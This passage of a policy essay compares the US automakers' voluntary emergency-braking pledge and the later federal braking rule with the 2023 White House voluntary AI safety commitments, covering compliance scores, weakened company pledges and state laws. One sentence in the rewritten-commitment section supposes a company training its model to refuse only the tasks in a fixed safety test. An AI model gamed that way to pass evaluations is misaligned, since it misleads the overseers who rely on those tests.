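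NHTSA also explained why the pledge was not enough. It credited the pledge with getting AEB onto about 90% of light vehicles built in 2022. But only about 65% of new vehicles met the tougher tests in the agency's own rating program, and neither those tests nor the pledge's ensured that a system would prevent the crashes that kill or seriously injure people. The agency described voluntary measures as a supplement to federal standards, not a substitute. It noted that electronic stability control and rear visibility technology had each reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of the rating program. It also doubted that the market would spread pedestrian AEB as quickly, because it protects people other than the car's buyer.

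This was a striking change from January 2017, when NHTSA had denied the advocates' petition partly because of the pledge. The two positions are, strictly speaking, compatible, because the petition hadn't asked for pedestrian AEB, and by 2024 NHTSA had seen model year 2019 and 2020 vehicles repeatedly avoid contact at speeds above those in its existing tests. But the pledge's low test speed was already known in 2017, as was the fact that most serious crashes happen at higher speeds.

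### The lawsuit and the delay

Automakers supported AEB in general and opposed this standard. They objected most to the no-contact requirement, arguing that it was impracticable and would cause more false braking. John Bozzella, president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told NPR that it would trade fewer front-end collisions for more rear-end ones. (The PARTS results can't rule this out, because of the blind spot in the method.)

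The group and several manufacturers petitioned for changes in June 2024. That November, NHTSA made minor concessions but kept the main requirements. Bozzella complained that the agency had "tossed aside" a ten-year partnership that had put AEB in almost all new vehicles.

On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the rule. It argued that the standard was "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), cited the voluntary commitment as background. William Wallace of Consumer Reports, which had helped monitor the pledge, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in the organization's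 *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

The court has not ruled on the standard. The new Trump administration began reviewing it within days of taking office, and in February 2025 the court granted the government's unopposed request to pause the case. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

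On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major automakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that more time would ensure reliable systems. The agency would keep the main performance requirements for now, but asked for comments on whether they are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking. The original deadlines remain in effect until the agency adopts the change.

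Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that automakers already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase also found it odd for the government to delay the rule while speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

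The 90% figure is a poor argument because, as Chase had told NPR two years earlier, "Just putting AEB into a car doesn't mean 'problem solved.'" Most of those systems never had to meet anything like the new standard. IIHS's tests are a better argument. Some cars could already avoid a stationary car at 43 mph in 2023, and IIHS told NHTSA that year that complete avoidance in the proposed tests was achievable and that the rule needed no phase-in. But the same tests partly support NHTSA, because half the cars failed at 43 mph and the rule requires every new model to succeed at 50 mph.

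Based on NHTSA's estimate, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths if no vehicle met the standard early. The actual number should be lower, because NHTSA expected many models to comply ahead of time as companies redesigned them. However, several companies left much of their work on the pledge until its final year, so a later deadline would probably delay improvements at some of them.

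### Did the pledge save time?

In 2016 Mark Rosekind said the pledge would bring AEB to market two years sooner than regulation, though NHTSA elsewhere estimated three years. The automakers met the main target in August 2023. The federal AEB rule, FMVSS No. 127, will bind them six years after that, or eight years if NHTSA's proposal is adopted.

That comparison makes the pledge look better than it should. The forecast was for a rule begun in 2016, but NHTSA didn't begin one that year. It started more than five years later, and the rule it wrote required much more.

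A fairer comparison assumes that a rule begun in March 2016 would have moved at the pace of the real one. The real rule's original deadline falls about seven years and nine months after Congress ordered it. At that pace, the 2016 rule would have taken effect at the end of 2023, about four months after the pledge's target. If the proposed extension is included, the date becomes the end of 2025, a little over two years after the target. A rule on low-speed braking might have been quicker because the technology was simpler, or slower because Congress had not ordered it. The forecast that the pledge would save two years was reasonable, but it could have saved almost no time.

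### Did it hold back a stronger rule?

The pledge's defenders can fairly say that nearly all new cars had basic AEB years before any law required it. Joan Claybrook, a critic of the pledge, warned in 2016 that voluntary agreements would discourage NHTSA's own research, and said the companies' main gain was "avoiding regulation". Rosekind replied that the agency had given up nothing, because "we can always do rulemaking".

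Claybrook was wrong about the research. NHTSA continued its work on pedestrian AEB after the pledge and published a draft test procedure in November 2019. Her prediction about regulation was closer to what happened than Rosekind's. NHTSA could still regulate, but it cited the pledge when it refused to start a rulemaking in 2017, and it did not propose a rule for cars until Congress had ordered one.

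A rule might not have come sooner without the pledge. The administration that took office in January 2017 told agencies to identify two regulations for repeal for every new one, which would have seriously hindered any AEB rule. A rule written then would probably also have been weaker than FMVSS No. 127. NHTSA cited the technology's progress since 2016 as a reason for setting a higher standard.

The pledge also made the eventual rule cheaper. Because most cars already had the sensors, NHTSA could expect software to provide most of the improvement. In a statement, the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that had supported the pledge, welcomed the 2023 proposal as the step it had hoped the pledge would lead to. The industry instead cited the pledge's success to argue that the government should have continued to rely on partnership.

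The pledge probably reduced the pressure for a basic AEB rule. That mattered little for drivers, who got basic AEB anyway. Pedestrians have more reason to object, because the pledge didn't cover them and the first federal requirement to protect them may now not apply until 2031.

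## What the pledge can and cannot show about AI companies' commitments

### Eight promises to the White House

On July 21, 2023, six weeks before the braking pledge's main deadline, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises.

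Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to powerful new ones. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), defines these as models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model is released. If it means the day of release, a company that trails its rivals might never release a model that the promises cover. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), avoids this problem by comparing each model with its own maker's best one. But it also narrows the promise on testing by requiring the later signatories to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

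The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither text sets a deadline or assigns anyone to check compliance.

### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of them each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 76%, and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. The average company score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

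| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using internal and outside "red teams" that try to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Help users identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 64% |
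| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives 17%, not 23%, for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). The difference is due to Palantir, which the introduction lists among eleven companies with a score of zero but which gets full marks in the detailed results. This commitment has the lowest score with either figure.

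A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without disclosing it. The companies had promised to publish only reports on their models. The problem is worst for the security of model weights. Describing defenses in detail would help thieves, so a company that scored zero could have excellent security or none.

Points can also mislead, because fourteen companies got full marks on the promise to identify AI-generated audio and images, many because they had no models that produced any. Without the four indicators for that promise, the overall average falls to about 47%.

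The scores also don't show that signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz may not have changed their plans because of the AEB pledge, since they had AEB on nearly all their cars in its first year of reporting.

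Anyone could check Ford's progress on automatic emergency braking in a public docket. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, had to e-mail Amazon's press office in December 2024 to ask what the company had done about its AI commitments. The office replied that it was still waiting for information because of staff absences.

### What has changed since

The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments. Most of the promises that companies have since weakened are separate ones, made in their own safety policies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)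 cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), the company replaced this commitment in February 2026 with recommendations for the whole industry, public goals against which it will grade itself, and measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do.

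Anthropic said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that a company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment. The difficulty of measurement was probably real, but it is also a reason to doubt any promise that depends on a threshold nobody can measure.

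Three states have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 1, 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

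When the White House commitments were new, Ee and O'Brien asked in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* whether the commitments would help or block regulation. GovAI and Anthropic both credit the companies' voluntary frameworks with informing the California and New York laws, so voluntary action has apparently helped regulation at the state level. It is less clear whether these laws overlap enough with the White House commitments to end them, since the commitments also cover matters like watermarking and rewards for finding flaws, and nobody has the job of deciding.

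Federal policy still relies on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government limited access to certain models shortly before release. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), published by BBB National Programs, argues that such reviews help officials understand risks but that accountability also needs standards and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programs, so it has an interest in the matter.

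### The two cases compared

| | The pledge | The White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | One safety feature on nearly all new cars | Eight kinds of conduct |
| Evidence of success | A track test and a 95% share of production | No criteria |
| Deadline | August 2023 for most vehicles | None |
| Progress reports | Yearly figures in a public docket | Reports on new models, but none on the commitments |
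| Monitor | NHTSA and IIHS | None |
| Coverage | More than 99% of the US market | No xAI, Mistral or Chinese developers |

Better drafting could have removed some of these differences. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, fit each company's role, and require each company to report publicly on what it has done. The pledge did all of this reasonably well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments, including a later set from a summit in Seoul, as "failing" on four of six criteria for good governance and "strained" on the other two.

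Other differences come from the technology. Companies were already selling AEB when they signed, and IIHS had a test for it that was still usable for the pledge a decade after it was published. Even so, the pass mark fell far behind what the better systems could do. AI tests become outdated much faster, as Anthropic's laboratory trial shows. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into rules, and doubts that there will be as much time with AI.

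The biggest difference between the two cases is in the incentives. An automaker that fitted AEB early gave up some income from option packages, but it didn't risk falling permanently behind its competitors, whereas an AI company that pauses might. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies would all benefit if everyone were careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the others. This is a serious problem for a promise to pause and a minor one for a promise to publish a report. The AEB pledge is therefore a much better guide to promises that carry little competitive risk than to promises that could leave a company behind.

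Potential embarrassment is an obstacle as well as cost. All sixteen AI companies published their models' capabilities, which helps advertise the models, but Wang and colleagues found that only five published safety evaluations. Posting these evaluations online costs little, but they can embarrass the company.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers who can choose whether to commit to safety. In the model, commitments lead to good outcomes when peers or an institution punish those who break them. The automakers kept their promise even though they faced no formal punishment for breaking it, which suggests that publicity can be enough when compliance costs little. Their example is not evidence that publicity would be enough for an AI company that stood to lose its lead.

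AI companies face some legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "advance" privacy, whereas it could easily describe a false figure for AEB. NHTSA could also have required AEB under its existing powers, while the White House could offer AI companies only the prospect of an executive order and new legislation.

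### Rewriting a commitment in the pledge's form

The promise to test models for dangers shows how much of this better drafting could fix. The July 2023 text commits companies to a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major releases. Rewritten in the form of the pledge, with invented numbers, it might read:

> From January 1, 2025, at least 95% of the major models the company releases each year will pass a fixed test that an independent laboratory runs before release. In the test, novices attempt a set of tasks related to biological and cyber attacks. A model passes if novices using it succeed at most 10 percentage points more often than novices using only a search engine. By March 31 of the following year, the company will publish how many models it released and how many passed.

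Outsiders could now tell whether the company had kept its promise. The new version also makes release depend on the results, a condition that Ee and O'Brien noticed was missing from the original.

The 95% threshold would work badly for AI models, though. A company that released fewer than 20 models would miss it if even one failed the test, while a company that released 20 could meet it even if its most dangerous model failed. An automaker that leaves AEB off 5% of its cars loses roughly 5% of the benefit, because crashes are spread across the fleet. But millions of people can use a single AI model, and one bad release could do most of the harm, so the threshold for AI would have to be 100%.

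The new version also covers much less than the original, which includes self-replication, control of physical systems, and bias, and commits companies to improving the tests themselves. The new version drops those parts because no agreed test exists for them, much as the pledge left out pedestrians. The 10-point limit is arbitrary, and a company could train its model to refuse the particular tasks in the test. An automaker could likewise tune its system to brake for an inflatable car, but researchers could later check AEB against millions of real crashes, whereas a similar check of safeguards against biological attacks would require real attacks.

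The promise to publish reports on new models would lose the least if rewritten, and very little overall. It would need a list of required headings and a deadline, such as the day of release. The promise to protect model weights would probably need a confidential auditor, so it would lack the public figures that made the braking pledge easy to track.

### IIHS as a model for AI testing

No one appears to have based an argument about AI on the pledge itself, so no one else has criticized the comparison with the White House commitments. Graig's *Regulating safety in a semi-autonomous world* discusses the 2015 agreement that preceded the pledge, but in connection with regulating cars. Writers on AI have been more interested in IIHS.

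Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, argues that AI companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and that an independent testing body could close the gap. He attributes IIHS's influence to its expert staff, tests that change as cars do, and public trust built on financial independence. An AI equivalent could get its money from insurers, if a market for AI insurance develops, or from a trust that the largest AI companies set up. Frazier admits that car crashes are immediate and easy to observe, while some harms from AI may take years to develop and baffle even experts.

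Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks the insurers' role matters most. Several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July 2026, would have AI developers choose and pay licensed private auditors. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had an incentive to please the companies whose securities they rated. Auto insurers, by contrast, pay when cars hurt people, so they want IIHS's ratings to be accurate. Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers the same reason to assess AI honestly.

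Weil argues, against a common objection, that insurers could set prices without a record of AI catastrophes. He says they insured satellites and nuclear reactors before such records existed, and could charge more where the evidence is thin. He concedes that extreme risks are harder, because an insurer that could never pay for a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would leave those risks to public oversight and other tools, but argues that precautions such as better security reduce both ordinary and extreme losses.

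Insurers were already paying for injured pedestrians in 2016, yet the pledge that IIHS helped negotiate left pedestrians out and set a low pass mark. A financial stake in safety can make a tester honest, but it doesn't ensure that the tester will negotiate strict terms. IIHS arguably contributed more through its own ratings, which it could tighten without asking the automakers. An AI testing body would need the same freedom. It would also need access to unreleased models, which it can't buy the way IIHS can buy cars from a dealer.

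### What one kept promise can prove

The pledge attracts attention partly because the companies kept it, so it provides almost no evidence about how often companies keep such promises. Someone looking for a success to study would find one whether companies kept 5% or 95% of their promises, as long as there were enough promises to choose from.

Case studies from other industries have the same problem. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, but it describes both as industries in which company consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes". Because both cases are successes by that account, they can suggest how cooperation works, but not how likely it is to work.

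In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke searched more widely, starting from 20 leads and finding six cases that resembled AI development and had enough information to study. The two most successful were the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA. Web searches and published histories tend to turn up the efforts that people remember, so two out of six should not be read as a success rate. Loke also looked for cases with minimal government involvement, a criterion that would exclude both the pledge and the White House commitments.

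Loke tentatively concludes that self-governance is more likely when the risk is prominent, the industry is small, the government seems ready to step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. Governments usually write the rules into law afterwards. The automakers were a fairly small group with a regulator that could act, and a federal rule did follow. The leading AI developers are also few, but the threat of federal intervention has been weaker.

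The best reply to the selection problem is that a single success can still show which design features help if something varied within it. General Motors met the deadline for its light vehicles but left AEB off most of its heavier ones, which had three more years. That difference is some evidence that deadlines help, even if people study the pledge because it succeeded. The braking test and the yearly reports applied to both groups, so the comparison can't show how much either contributed. Finding out would require comparing pledges with and without these features, chosen before anyone knew which ones the companies had kept.
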